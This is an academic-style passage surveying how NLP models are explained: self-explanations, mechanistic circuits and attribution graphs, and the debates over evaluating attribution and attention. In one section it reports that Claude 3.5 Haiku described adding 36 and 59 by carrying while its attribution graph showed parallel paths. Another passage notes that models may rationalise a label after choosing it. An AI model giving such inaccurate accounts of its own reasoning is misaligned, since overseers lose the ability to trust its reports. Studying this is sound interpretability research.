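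As with a chain of thought, the model may also choose the label first and then write formulas that lead to it. For the child in the swing, it could add the formula that every woman standing behind a child is the child's mother, which would help the solver prove an entailment. A reader could see that this formula is false, but the problem is harder to notice when the formulas are true. A model that relies on the word "sleeping" could choose "contradiction" and then correctly write that nobody who is inspecting something is asleep. One test is to change "inspects" to "naps" in the premise and see whether the model still writes formulas about a man inspecting something.

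Running the program thus explains the whole system's answer, but the language model now outputs the program rather than the answer. The solver's proof doesn't explain why the model wrote that program, which is the same kind of question as why InferSent answered "contradiction".

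## Explanations of a network's internal mechanism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine a network's internal parts to find out why it produced an output. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. The field's explanations mostly consist of features, circuits and attribution graphs.

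### Features, circuits and attribution graphs

A feature is a property that a network represents internally, such as a curve in an image or a mention of Texas in a text. Many neurons (units that each produce one activation) are harder to interpret because they respond to several unrelated features. They likely do so because networks represent more features than they have neurons.

Suppose a network has only two neurons but has to register three properties, of which only one is ever present at a time. It could use these three pairs of activations:

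(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87).

The first neuron alone can't distinguish the second property from the third, but the pair of activations identifies each one. Researchers therefore look for features in patterns across many neurons. A common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to approximate a list of activations *x* as

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …,

where each *dᵢ* is a fixed pattern and most of the amounts *zᵢ* are zero for any given input.

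The word "feature" is ambiguous, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. It can mean the pattern inside the network, which philosophers call the vehicle, or the property the pattern represents, which they call the content. For example, asking where a network represents Texas is a question about the vehicle, and asking whether it represents Texas at all is a question about the content.

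A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them that together perform a task. For example, features for windows, wheels and car bodies in an image network may feed into a feature for cars. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define a circuit as the smallest part of the network responsible for a task.

An attribution graph traces how features led to one particular output. *Circuit Tracing* introduced the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the company Anthropic released in October 2024. They made the graphs as follows:

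1. They trained a replacement for some of the model's components, in which 30 million features approximate the work of the original neurons.
2. For each prompt, they added "error nodes" to make up the difference between the replacement and the original. They also copied the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words.
3. They computed how strongly each feature affected other features and the output, then removed the parts that mattered little.
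4. They labelled the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and grouped features with related labels.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also links "Dallas" directly to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route. To check the two-step route, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features in the original model and activated "California" features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

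### Is this a fourth form of explanation?

A circuit resembles a highlight, since each is a selection from something larger. Researchers test them in similar ways, checking whether a circuit gives roughly the same output as the whole network and whether highlighted words are sufficient for a prediction. But a circuit includes connections between parts of the network, while a highlight only selects parts of the input.

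The simplified Dallas graph looks more like a structured explanation, and one could turn it into two sentences, "Dallas is in Texas" and "The capital of Texas is Austin." These sentences justify the answer, but they would be just as true if the model had memorised "Austin" without representing Texas. The arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" in the graph means that activity in one group of features increases activity in another, whereas an arrow in an entailment tree means that one sentence follows from others.

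One could also write the causal claims in a fixed format, such as "Activating X increases Y", which would then fit Wiegreffe and Marasović's description of a structured explanation. The underlying graph would not fit it, because its nodes are patterns of activation and its links are numerical strengths. So Wiegreffe and Marasović's three forms don't cover every format in which people explain networks. Adding mechanistic explanations as a fourth form would fill that gap, but readers would still have to find out whether an arrow stands for a cause or a logical step, because the same diagram can show either.

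### Four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define mechanistic explanations by what they claim and not by their format. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they set four conditions:

- *Model-level.* The explanation is about the neural network itself. It isn't about the larger system that chooses words from the network's probabilities, adds them to the text or uses other tools.
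- *Ontic.* It refers to things that really exist in the network.
- *Causal-mechanistic.* It gives a continuous chain of causes that ends in the output, with no unexplained gaps.
- *Falsifiable.* It makes predictions that a test could contradict.

An explanation can meet some of these conditions and fail others. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but gives no chain of causes. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" gives a chain of causes, but one of them, the aether, doesn't exist.

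The table shows how the conditions apply to the highlight of "track" and "yard", a self-explanation, and a circuit. The verdicts follow from the definitions, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't discuss these exact cases.

| Condition | Highlight | Self-explanation | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level | Yes, if it concerns the network's probabilities | Usually not | Yes |
| Ontic | The words exist, but in the input | Only if the factors it names exist in the network | Yes, if its parts match real ones |
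| Causal-mechanistic | No, it has nothing between the words and the output | No, it leaves most of the chain out | Yes, if it has no gaps |
| Falsifiable | Yes, once someone states what the marks mean | Yes, if it implies something testable | Yes, by intervening on its parts |

The first verdict on self-explanations is disputable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi class reading chains of thought as a system-level method, and a system has to run the network many times to produce a self-explanation. But the text can still contain a claim about the network, for instance that the word "sleeping" raised the probability of "contradiction". The causal-mechanistic condition is a better reason to exclude self-explanations, since even a true claim like this omits every step between the word and the probability.

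An explanation that fails the conditions can still have value. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they are marking a boundary, not ranking methods, and they regard the focus on models over systems as partly a historical accident.

An attribution graph doesn't strictly pass either. Its error nodes have no interpretation, and it takes the attention patterns as given, so its chain of causes has gaps. Its features also belong to the replacement model, and researchers need further tests to show that they correspond to anything in the original model. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give partial credit to methods that explain part of a network. That seems sensible, since the strict standard would probably exclude nearly every existing account of a large language model.

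They also distinguish behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. An account is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. The copy from the section on definitions is a second network with the same outputs but different internal steps, so it is only behaviourally faithful.

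### Why a valid explanation can still be poor

The complete record of a computation, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the "straightforward explanation", meets all four conditions. It is about the network, it lists only real operations, it has no gaps, and anyone can check it by repeating the calculation. It amounts to a formal proof that the network gives a particular output for a particular input, but a reader learns almost nothing from it about why the network gives that output.

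Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a list of explanatory virtues from the philosophy of science to separate good explanations from merely valid ones. They think the most important virtues are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. A fruitful explanation correctly predicts observations that weren't used to construct it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give three measures of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities in the explanation, conciseness is the number of bits needed to write it down, and complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently. Picking one feature from a list of 30 million takes about 25 bits, while picking two from a list of 1,000 takes about 20, so the first explanation is more parsimonious but the second is more concise. Counting only active features therefore gives researchers a reason to keep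 making the list longer and its features more specialised. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that using conciseness instead avoids this problem in sparse autoencoders.

Unification is how far an explanation ties different observations together. For observations *x*₁, …, *xₙ* and an explanation *E*, they define it as the average of

log [ *P*(*x*₁, …, *xₙ* | *E*) / (*P*(*x*₁ | *E*) × … × *P*(*xₙ* | *E*)) ]

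over the data that *E* leads us to expect. Suppose a researcher tries to disable a component that, according to *E*, a model uses both for sums and for dates. The attempt has a 50% chance of working. If it works, both answers will be wrong, and otherwise both will be right. Each of these outcomes has a probability of 0.5, but multiplying the separate probabilities would give only 0.25. The ratio is 2, so *E* has one bit of unification. An explanation that treated the two answers as unrelated would have none.

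An explanation is hard to vary if changing its details makes it worse. One of the examples that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt from the physicist David Deutsch is the Greek myth that winter comes when the goddess Demeter misses her daughter. The myth predicts one winter a year, but so would the same story about another goddess. The tilt of the earth's axis also explains why Australia and Greece have winter at different times, and one can't replace the tilt with something else and keep that prediction. In their formula, an explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

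log(accuracy) − complexity,

so that no small edit gives a better balance. The maximum presumably has to be strict, because swapping one goddess for another changes neither term.

The complete record fails all three measures. It compresses nothing, covers each input separately, and is easy to vary, since rounding a weight from 0.70812 to 0.708 would shorten the record and usually leave the output unchanged.

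Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend the virtues as signs that an explanation is true. The complete record is certainly true and has several of them, including accuracy and consistency, but it lacks the three they consider most important. I don't think this refutes their view, because signs of truth are useful when we aren't sure whether an explanation is true, as with a proposed circuit, and we can check the record by recomputing it. But it does show that simplicity has a second role, which is to make an explanation understandable.

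### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found a case where a model's explanation of how it got an answer doesn't match its attribution graph. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

The graph has no carrying in it. Instead, two paths run in parallel:

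- One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 leads to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to "the sum is near 92".
- The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a "lookup" feature for that combination, which leads to "the sum ends in 5".

The paths then join. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. The estimate is off by 3, but the last digit can correct any error smaller than 5.

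The carrying account correctly explains why 95 is the right answer, but the question was how the model got it, and the graph indicates that most of the account is false as an answer to that question. The part about 6 and 9 was roughly true, since the model does combine these digits. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its training rewarded correct sums however it computed them, but it learned to explain them by imitating explanations in its training texts, which presumably describe the school method.

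Both methods give 95, so a correct answer can't show which account is right, but an intervention can. Lindsey and colleagues found that the same lookup feature was active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of a journal, published in 1995. When they replaced "6 + 9" with "9 + 9", the model wrote 1998. This confirms that the feature controls the last digit, but it doesn't rule out carrying, since 15 and 18 both carry a 1. Replacing "6 + 9" with "1 + 3" in 36 + 59 would be a better test. The last digit would become 4, with nothing to carry, so the school method would give 84. If the estimate stayed near 92, the parallel paths would give 94.

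The graph doesn't explain the attention patterns, so it can't show how the model came to draw on the right digits. It omits the contents of the error nodes and anything the researchers removed as unimportant. It also doesn't explain how the model recognises that a journal citation calls for addition, which Lindsey and colleagues leave for future work. Many features in their arithmetic graphs only indicate that the text is about numbers. The model needs these features to answer, but they don't help explain why it answered 95 rather than 96.

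Some of their tests also provide stronger evidence than others. In some interventions, they hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that effects before that layer will agree with the graph's direct links. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They published successful cases, but estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

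### Two mechanisms for one network

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, gives a different account of addition. It reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase, and add them with a version of the "clock" method of adding angles. Lindsey and colleagues studied a different model, so both accounts may be right. It is only a guess, but the accounts may also be related, because a point's height on the helix could give a number's rough size and its angle could give the last digit.

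The conflict is harder to avoid when two explanations concern the same network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe such a case, which Wu and colleagues noticed in 2024. The networks learn group operations, such as modular addition or combining two shuffles of a pack of cards into one. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) gave seemingly valid mechanistic explanations of the same model, but they contradict each other.

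Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine its value. In a 2025 paper, Méloux and colleagues raised the analogous question of whether running every possible test on a network would identify a single mechanism. Williams and colleagues include the paper among the significant critiques of the field.

Sometimes two accounts conflict because each is incomplete. Suppose that a network computes its answer twice, along identical paths A and B, and can output the answer from either. One researcher finds path A, which reproduces every output by itself, and another finds path B. Both circuits are behaviourally faithful. The completeness test for circuits detects the problem. If *C* is the circuit, *M* the whole network and *F* measures performance, then

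|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

should be small for every set of parts *K* in the circuit. Deleting an essential part of path A breaks the first researcher's circuit, but the network still answers by path B, so the difference is large. The complete circuit contains both paths.

Other conflicts between explanations are only about wording. If some activations encode the sum of two numbers, someone could also describe them as encoding the average, which a later step doubles. Both descriptions predict the same effect for every intervention, so no intervention can distinguish them.

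When accounts make different predictions, an experiment should be able to decide between them, but the result may be unclear if each account is approximate and fails in different places. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would compare the accounts by their virtues, and they find compact proofs the most promising method for this. A researcher uses an explanation to write a program that proves a minimum accuracy for the network. A better explanation should make the proof shorter, the guaranteed accuracy higher, or both. For example, one could prove that a network adds two-digit numbers correctly by running it on all 10,000 pairs. If an explanation establishes that one path through the network depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, 100 cases are enough for that path. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees this way for much larger models.

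Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that a network has a single underlying explanation, which they call its ur-explanation. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if the theories weren't at least roughly true. They reason similarly that a network that predicts new data well must contain something close to the real structure of that data, and that an account that correctly predicts the network's activations at every layer is probably close to its ur-explanation.

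This is a reasonable argument that a successful account is roughly true, but it doesn't show that only one account could succeed. Two accounts apparently succeeded for the group operations. Matching the activations at every layer wouldn't rule out a second account either, since both may predict the same activations but describe their role differently.

Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. For example, sparse autoencoders of different sizes may divide the same activations into fewer or more features, which many researchers treat as a fault in the method. Williams and colleagues compare this to biology, where an organ, a cell and a molecule are all real parts of an animal and the useful level depends on the question. The comparison is convincing for accounts at different levels of detail, but it doesn't help when accounts at the same level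 contradict each other, because asking a different question can't make both true. McCracken and colleagues' proposal that the clock and pizza networks share a single, more abstract algorithm is a better way to resolve such conflicts, provided the shared description still makes predictions that could fail.

### Putting internal parts into words

Every label in an attribution graph is a short free-text explanation of an internal part of the network. The label "Texas", for example, is the researchers' description of a pattern of activations, so it can be wrong even if the graph shows the causal links correctly.

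Ayonrinde and Jaburi take three criteria for testing a label from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about that property, if the network uses that information, and if the pattern can misrepresent, meaning that inserting it where the property is absent can cause the corresponding mistake. The "Texas" features do well on these criteria. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the "Texas" features less active while leaving the features for capitals almost unchanged, so the "Texas" features seem to carry information about the state. Replacing them with "California" features made the model answer as though Dallas were in California, which shows that the model uses such features and that they can misrepresent.

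A label can pass these tests and still be too crude. One of the features labeled "Texas" responds to text about law and government in Texas. The label leaves out that detail, which makes no difference to the question about Dallas but might matter a great deal in a question about a court case. Lindsey and colleagues call their labels very rough.

A label can also be more accurate than it first appears. The "6 + 9" feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements that contained no sums. Lindsey and colleagues found that the label still applied, because predicting one measurement's end time meant adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The measurement had started at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so minute 45 was a plausible end time.

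Nobody could examine 30 million features this carefully, so researchers also use language models to label each feature from texts that activate it. They can test a label by giving it to a reader who doesn't know where the feature is active and asking the reader to predict which new texts will activate it. This is forward simulation applied to a part of the network. If a feature is active in 10 of 1,000 texts, and the label "numbers" leads the reader to predict 300, including the right 10, then the label fits every text that activates the feature but is far too broad. Even perfect predictions would establish only the first of Harding's criteria, because they show when the feature is active and not what the network does with it.

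Labels can be combined to describe a whole list of activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi outline a procedure in which a sparse autoencoder finds which features are present, and those features' labels make up the description. The description leaves out anything the autoencoder misses.

Researchers can also train a language model as a translator that takes activations as input and describes them in sentences. As with a self-explanation, the description may be a good guess about the situation rather than a report of what the activations contain. A translator that has also read the prompt about Dallas could write "Texas" without using the activations. So the translator should not see the prompt, and researchers should test whether changing the activations changes the description. If they swap "Texas" for "California" in the activations and the original model answers "Sacramento" while the description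 still mentions Texas, the description leaves out what determined the answer. If the description changes but the answer doesn't, the translator may have found information in the activations that the original model doesn't use.

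## Why comparing methods requires a definition

Highlights, circuits and self-explanations can give different accounts of the same output, and so can two methods that both produce highlights. Anyone who has to choose a method will want to know which is best, and researchers usually answer by giving each method a score. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Are Interpretations Fairly Evaluated?*, argue that such scores can't show which method is more faithful until researchers have defined what an explanation is. Their argument can be put in four steps:

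1. Every score measures a particular property, such as how far the network's confidence falls when someone removes the marked words.
2. Definitions of explanation differ over which property matters.
3. A method that looks for one property tends to beat other methods on a score that measures that property.
4. So if researchers rank methods without stating a definition, the winner may only be the method that best matches the score.

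The definitions compared earlier in the report are good evidence for the second step. The third step is an empirical claim, which Liu and colleagues tested.

### Two correct rankings of the same inputs

The problem arises even for a function that anyone can read. Take

*f* = 10*a* + *b*,

with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 5, so that *f* = 6. One common way to find the more important input is to use the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly. The gradient is 10 for *a* and 1 for *b*, so *a* comes first. Another way is to set each input to zero. The output then falls by 1 without *a* and by 5 without *b*, so *b* comes first.

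Both rankings are right, but they measure different things. Suppose someone buys 100 grams of cheese at £10 a kilo and 5 kilos of potatoes at £1 a kilo. Another 100 grams of cheese would add £1 to the bill and another 100 grams of potatoes only 10p, but the potatoes account for £5 of the £6 total.

Any test will favor one of the two methods. If researchers add 0.01 to each input separately, the output rises by 0.1 for *a* and by 0.01 for *b*, as the gradient predicts. If they remove each input instead, the method that sets inputs to zero scores better. Someone who ran only the removal test might report that gradients are unfaithful, even though the gradient correctly predicts the effect of small changes.

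Even "remove" needs a more specific definition. Suppose the shopper normally buys 4.9 kilos of potatoes and no cheese. Going back to those amounts would save 10p on potatoes and £1 on cheese, so the cheese would come first again. When Ju and colleagues compared deleting words with substituting them, they found that the choice of replacement matters for words too.

Some methods give different kinds of answers. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) separates methods that identify parts of the input from methods that identify training examples. For the race-dog pair, one method might mark "track", while another might name a training pair about a different dog, without which the network would have been less confident. These answers don't conflict, but only the first can be scored by its overlap with the words people highlight.

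### Three definitions and six methods

Liu and colleagues define importance through changes to the input *x* that lower *f*(*x*), the probability that a network gives to its predicted label. The input is a text with each word represented by a list of numbers (its embedding). The definitions differ in which changes they allow.

| Definition | Allowed change | Methods that follow from it |
|---|---|---|
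| Small changes | Move the embeddings anywhere within a distance *ε* | Vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad, iterative gradient |
| Erasure | Replace the embeddings of at most *s* words with zeros | Input times gradient, integrated gradients |
| Masking | Set at most *s* attention weights to zero | Ranked masking, which blocks the largest weights |

Under each definition, the important parts are the ones that lower *f* the most when changed. How much *f* falls is also the metric, so both the methods and the test come from the definition.

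Input times gradient shows how a method follows from a definition. Let *S* be a set of words and *x*₋ₛ the text after someone has erased them. If the network behaves roughly like a straight line near *x*, then

*f*(*x*₋ₛ) ≈ *f*(*x*) + ∇*f*(*x*) · (*x*₋ₛ − *x*).

Erasing word *n* takes its embedding *x*ₙ to zero, which is a change of −*x*ₙ, and leaves the other words alone. The fall in probability is therefore

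*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₋ₛ) ≈ Σ ∇ₙ*f*(*x*) · *x*ₙ,

where the sum runs over the erased words and ∇ₙ*f* is the gradient for word *n*. Each word contributes a separate amount, so the best words to erase are those with the largest product of gradient and embedding. For *f* = 10*a* + *b*, the products are 10 × 0.1 = 1 and 1 × 5 = 5. These match the results of setting each input to zero exactly, because this function really is a straight line.

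The approximation can fail badly for other functions. Suppose the output is *b* or 1, whichever is smaller, and *b* = 5. A slight change to *b* has no effect, so the gradient and its product with *b* are both 0, but setting *b* to zero lowers the output by 1. Integrated gradients handles this case by averaging the gradient as *b* goes from 5 to 0. The gradient is 1 for the last fifth of that range and 0 before it, so the average is 1/5, and 5 × 1/5 gives the correct drop of 1.

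A small change to the input lowers the output fastest when it goes against the gradient, which leads to the vanilla gradient method. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at 20 points around the input to reduce noise. The iterative method takes many small steps and recalculates the direction after each one.

Liu and colleagues tested the methods on three networks: an LSTM, which reads a text word by word; an LSTM with attention; and BERT, a larger pre-trained network. They used two datasets for telling positive from negative sentiment, SST2 and Yelp, and one for telling world news from business news, AGNews. They averaged each result over 300 randomly chosen test texts.

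Methods tended to score best on the metric from their own definition. The three gradient methods scored highest when the metric used small changes, the two erasure methods when it used erasure, and ranked masking when it used masking. Among methods that shared a definition, the more careful approximation usually scored higher. Iterative gradient was the best of the small-change methods, and integrated gradients scored higher than input times gradient on erasure. When the metric came from another definition, the order was more or less random. For example, integrated gradients was no longer consistently better than input times gradient.

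The wins under matching metrics are not very surprising, since each method is designed to maximise the quantity its metric measures. The comparison of the two erasure methods is more informative. Integrated gradients is more accurate at finding words whose erasure matters, but that advantage is no longer reliable under a different metric. This is good evidence that a ranking can depend on the metric rather than on how well a method does what it was designed to do. The evidence covers only binary classification and definitions based on perturbation, so it doesn't show how large the effect is for free-text explanations or circuits.

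A method's score can also depend on the network it is applied to. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues retrained networks to be less sensitive to words that people considered unimportant. The importance scores then matched people's choices better, even though the method had not changed. The LSTM's accuracy on SST2 fell slightly, from 0.802 to 0.791.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that explanations from different definitions have equal status, which is true only in the sense that each can answer its own question correctly. But someone who wants to know whether a decision would change if a patient's age were missing from the record has good reason to prefer erasure.

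### What the attention dispute was about

Liu and colleagues wrote partly in response to a dispute about the popular view that large attention weights mark important words. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if this view were right, attention weights should correlate with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

Most of their networks used a BiLSTM, which reads a text in both directions and produces a list of numbers *h*ₜ for each word. The network then computes weights *α*ₜ that add up to 1, and its prediction is

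*ŷ* = *σ*(*θ* · Σ *α*ₜ*h*ₜ),

where *θ* is fixed by training and *σ* converts the result into a probability.

In one negative film review, the network gave a large weight to "waste" and predicted a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Jain and Wallace kept everything else fixed and found a very different set of weights that put more weight on "was" and produced the same prediction. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction.

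This can happen because a BiLSTM mixes information from different words, so the list of numbers at "was" may contain information about "waste". Suppose, with invented numbers, that *θ* · *h*ₜ is −4.6 at both words. Then the prediction is *σ*(−4.6) ≈ 0.01 however the weight is divided between them. The weight shows where the network picked up the information but not which word it came from. Jain and Wallace suspect a cause of this kind. In simpler networks that don't mix information from different words, attention agreed much better with other measures. There were also exceptions among the BiLSTMs. For example, changing the weights did change the prediction when hospital notes contained a few clear signs of diabetes.

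Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the results about correlation but object to the experiments with alternative weights. A network computes its attention weights with a component that it learned along with the rest of the network, so weights that a researcher imposes on one text at a time don't come from any trained network. Wiegreffe and Pinter also hold that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

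Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete rival networks to copy an original network's predictions while using attention weights as different as possible, and found that such rivals exist. On IMDb film reviews, a rival with very different weights scored 0.905 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, and the original scored 0.902. But they also found that changing the weights without changing the predictions is considerably harder than earlier experiments had suggested.

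They then tested whether the weights helped another network. They built a simple one that processes each word without its neighbours and combines the results using weights from elsewhere. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple network's own training | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
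| The original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The rival network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original's weights were better than equal weights on all four datasets, while the rival's were worse than equal weights on SST and IMDb. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the attention component learns something meaningful about words from ordinary training. But this test doesn't show whether the weights describe the network they come from. A rival might move information from "waste" to "was" and then attend to "was". Its weights would accurately describe what it did, but they would be useless to a network that can't move information between words.

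Wiegreffe and Pinter say themselves that the answer depends on the definition. If an explanation only has to be a plausible reconstruction of a decision, the existence of a second explanation is no objection, and researchers should ask people what they find plausible. If an explanation has to show which inputs were responsible, alternative weights are a real problem. "Attention is explanation" can mean at least five things:

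| Possible meaning | Evidence from the two papers |
|---|---|
| The weights record how the network combined its internal lists | True by design |
| They rank words as gradients or deletion would | Mostly only weakly true for BiLSTMs |
| Very different weights would change the output | Often false, even for trained rivals |
| They identify words that help another network | Supported on four datasets |
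| People find them convincing | Neither paper tested this |

On this reading, Jain and Wallace agree with Wiegreffe and Pinter about most of the facts. They still disagree about what counts as a fair alternative set of weights, which is a question about experimental design, not just about words.

Liu and colleagues reject both of Jain and Wallace's requirements. They answer the first by saying that an explanation needn't resemble one that follows from another definition, and the second by pointing out that an explanation can change sharply while the output stays the same. For instance, if the output is the larger of *a* and *b*, then at *a* = 1.01 and *b* = 1 the gradient is 1 for *a* and 0 for *b*. Swapping the two values leaves the output at 1.01 but makes the gradient 0 for *a* and 1 for *b*. Both explanations are correct. But the example changes the input, whereas Jain and Wallace kept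 the text the same and changed the weights, so it isn't a full answer to them.

Later work has not settled the dispute. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, thought the criticism of recurrent networks such as BiLSTMs was justified, and proposed a word-level training objective that made attention a more credible explanation. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) advises extreme care in drawing conclusions from attention, but notes that the weights can help diagnose a model that focuses on the wrong parts of its data. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, claim that the formal arguments against attention are incorrect. They isolate a part of the weights, "efficient attention", which they say has a causal role in predicting the output.

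The networks have also changed. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) points out that the debate mostly concerned simple BiLSTM classifiers with one attention mechanism, whereas transformers, the design behind modern language models, have many. A conclusion about the attention weights in a 2019 classifier therefore may not apply to a current model.

### How much attribution methods disagree

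Jain and Wallace also measured how often methods disagree. They used Kendall's *τ*, which is the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On IMDb, the average *τ* between attention and gradients was 0.37, so the two methods ordered roughly 31% of pairs differently. On a dataset of posts about hockey and baseball, the average was only 0.08 for one label and 0.13 for the other. On SNLI, the averages for the three labels were between 0.36 and 0.42.

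Gradients and leave-one-out, which removes one word at a time, agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, except on SNLI. The difference in *τ* averaged more than 0.2. Adding this to the average *τ* for attention and leave-one-out suggests a *τ* of very roughly 0.5 between gradients and leave-one-out, which would still put about a quarter of pairs in opposite orders.

Some of this disagreement may not matter, since the relative ranking of words like "of" and "the" is unimportant. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that such words can lower *τ*. Comparing only the top few words would avoid this problem but require deciding how many to include. Jain and Wallace also say that gradients and leave-one-out are not a ground truth for judging attention, and that how strong a correlation should be is subjective.

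Some of the disagreement between methods may come from differences in what they measure. Jain and Wallace computed gradients with the attention weights held fixed, but when they removed a word, the network could compute new weights for the remaining words. Only the removal measure therefore includes the word's effect on attention.

For *f* = 10*a* + *b*, the gradient and the zeroing method rank the two inputs in opposite orders, so their rank correlation *τ* is −1, the lowest possible value, even though neither method is wrong. A low correlation shows that one method is mistaken only if both are meant to measure the same thing. A high correlation doesn't prove that either is right, because both may have the same fault.

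### Tests without an agreed purpose

Many early papers hardly tested their explanations. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 50 papers from the main language-processing conferences of the previous seven years. Of these, 32 had no standardised evaluation or only an informal one, such as a discussion of whether a few examples looked sensible. Twelve compared explanations with a supposed ground truth, and nine asked people to evaluate them; some did both. Many also did not say which quality they were evaluating.

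Researchers now have far more tests, including the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores for highlights, but they haven't agreed on what the tests should measure. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people from industry and universities between December 2023 and September 2024 (*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, 2025). Some mentioned the lack of agreed metrics, and others had trouble comparing explanations from different methods because there were no benchmarks for doing so. All 15 had used methods that alter the input, such as SHAP or LIME, but 11 said their methods were not sufficient for their goals.

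Interviewees also listed unclear definitions among the obstacles. Seven treated "explainability" and "interpretability" as interchangeable, and the researchers used these terms less consistently than the practitioners did. People can use different terms and still agree on a test. It is a bigger problem if two people both ask for "faithful" explanations but one means an erasure test and the other means a test that uses small changes. The two studies suggest that adding more tests has not been enough, but they can't measure a trend because the interview sample is small and the 2020 survey counted papers rather than people.

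### Is there a definition for every task?

Wiegreffe and Marasović hold that no definition covers all explanations, which might make it seem hopeless to ask for one. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) also finds no unified definition of interpretability.

We should expect definitions to vary. For SNLI, one could require explanations to resemble human reasons, but Wiegreffe and Marasović note that people may struggle to explain tasks such as detecting lies or predicting reoffending, even after intensive training. They also warn against turning one dataset's rules into universal requirements. For example, e-SNLI required explanations to make sense without the two input sentences, but an explanation can be valid without this property. They want each dataset's documentation to list the constraints an explanation must meet to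 be valid.

This is a strong case against using a single definition for every task, but Liu and colleagues' argument requires only that each comparison have a definition. If the right definition varies between tasks, stating it is even more important, because readers can't work it out from the word "explanation".

A general league table can be meaningless if it averages metrics with different definitions. For *f* = 10*a* + *b*, for example, one method ranks *a* first, and another, which answers a different question, ranks *b* first. Averaging the ranks produces a tie, which is the wrong answer to both questions.

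### Does the definition make the test circular?

A more serious objection is that if the metric comes from the definition, anyone can choose a definition that their method is bound to satisfy. Someone could define the important words as the first three in a text, mark those three, and get a perfect score. Liu and colleagues' procedure would not rule this out. They regard the choice of metric as subjective and dependent on the application or the audience.

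The comparison isn't entirely circular, because each tested method only approximates the best solution to its own problem. Finding the three words in a 20-word text whose erasure matters most would require checking 1,140 combinations, while input times gradient needs only one gradient calculation. The comparison shows how much accuracy this shortcut loses, which is useful only to someone who already wants to know about erasure.

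So the definition has to come from a question that someone has independently of the method. Testing an explanation on predictions that played no part in producing it also helps, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call fruitfulness. For instance, researchers could choose which phrases to highlight by replacing embeddings with zeros, then have people rewrite the highlighted phrases to mean the opposite. If the network's output doesn't change, the claim about zeroed embeddings may still be true, but we learn less from it about how the network handles real sentences.

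### Could something else decide?

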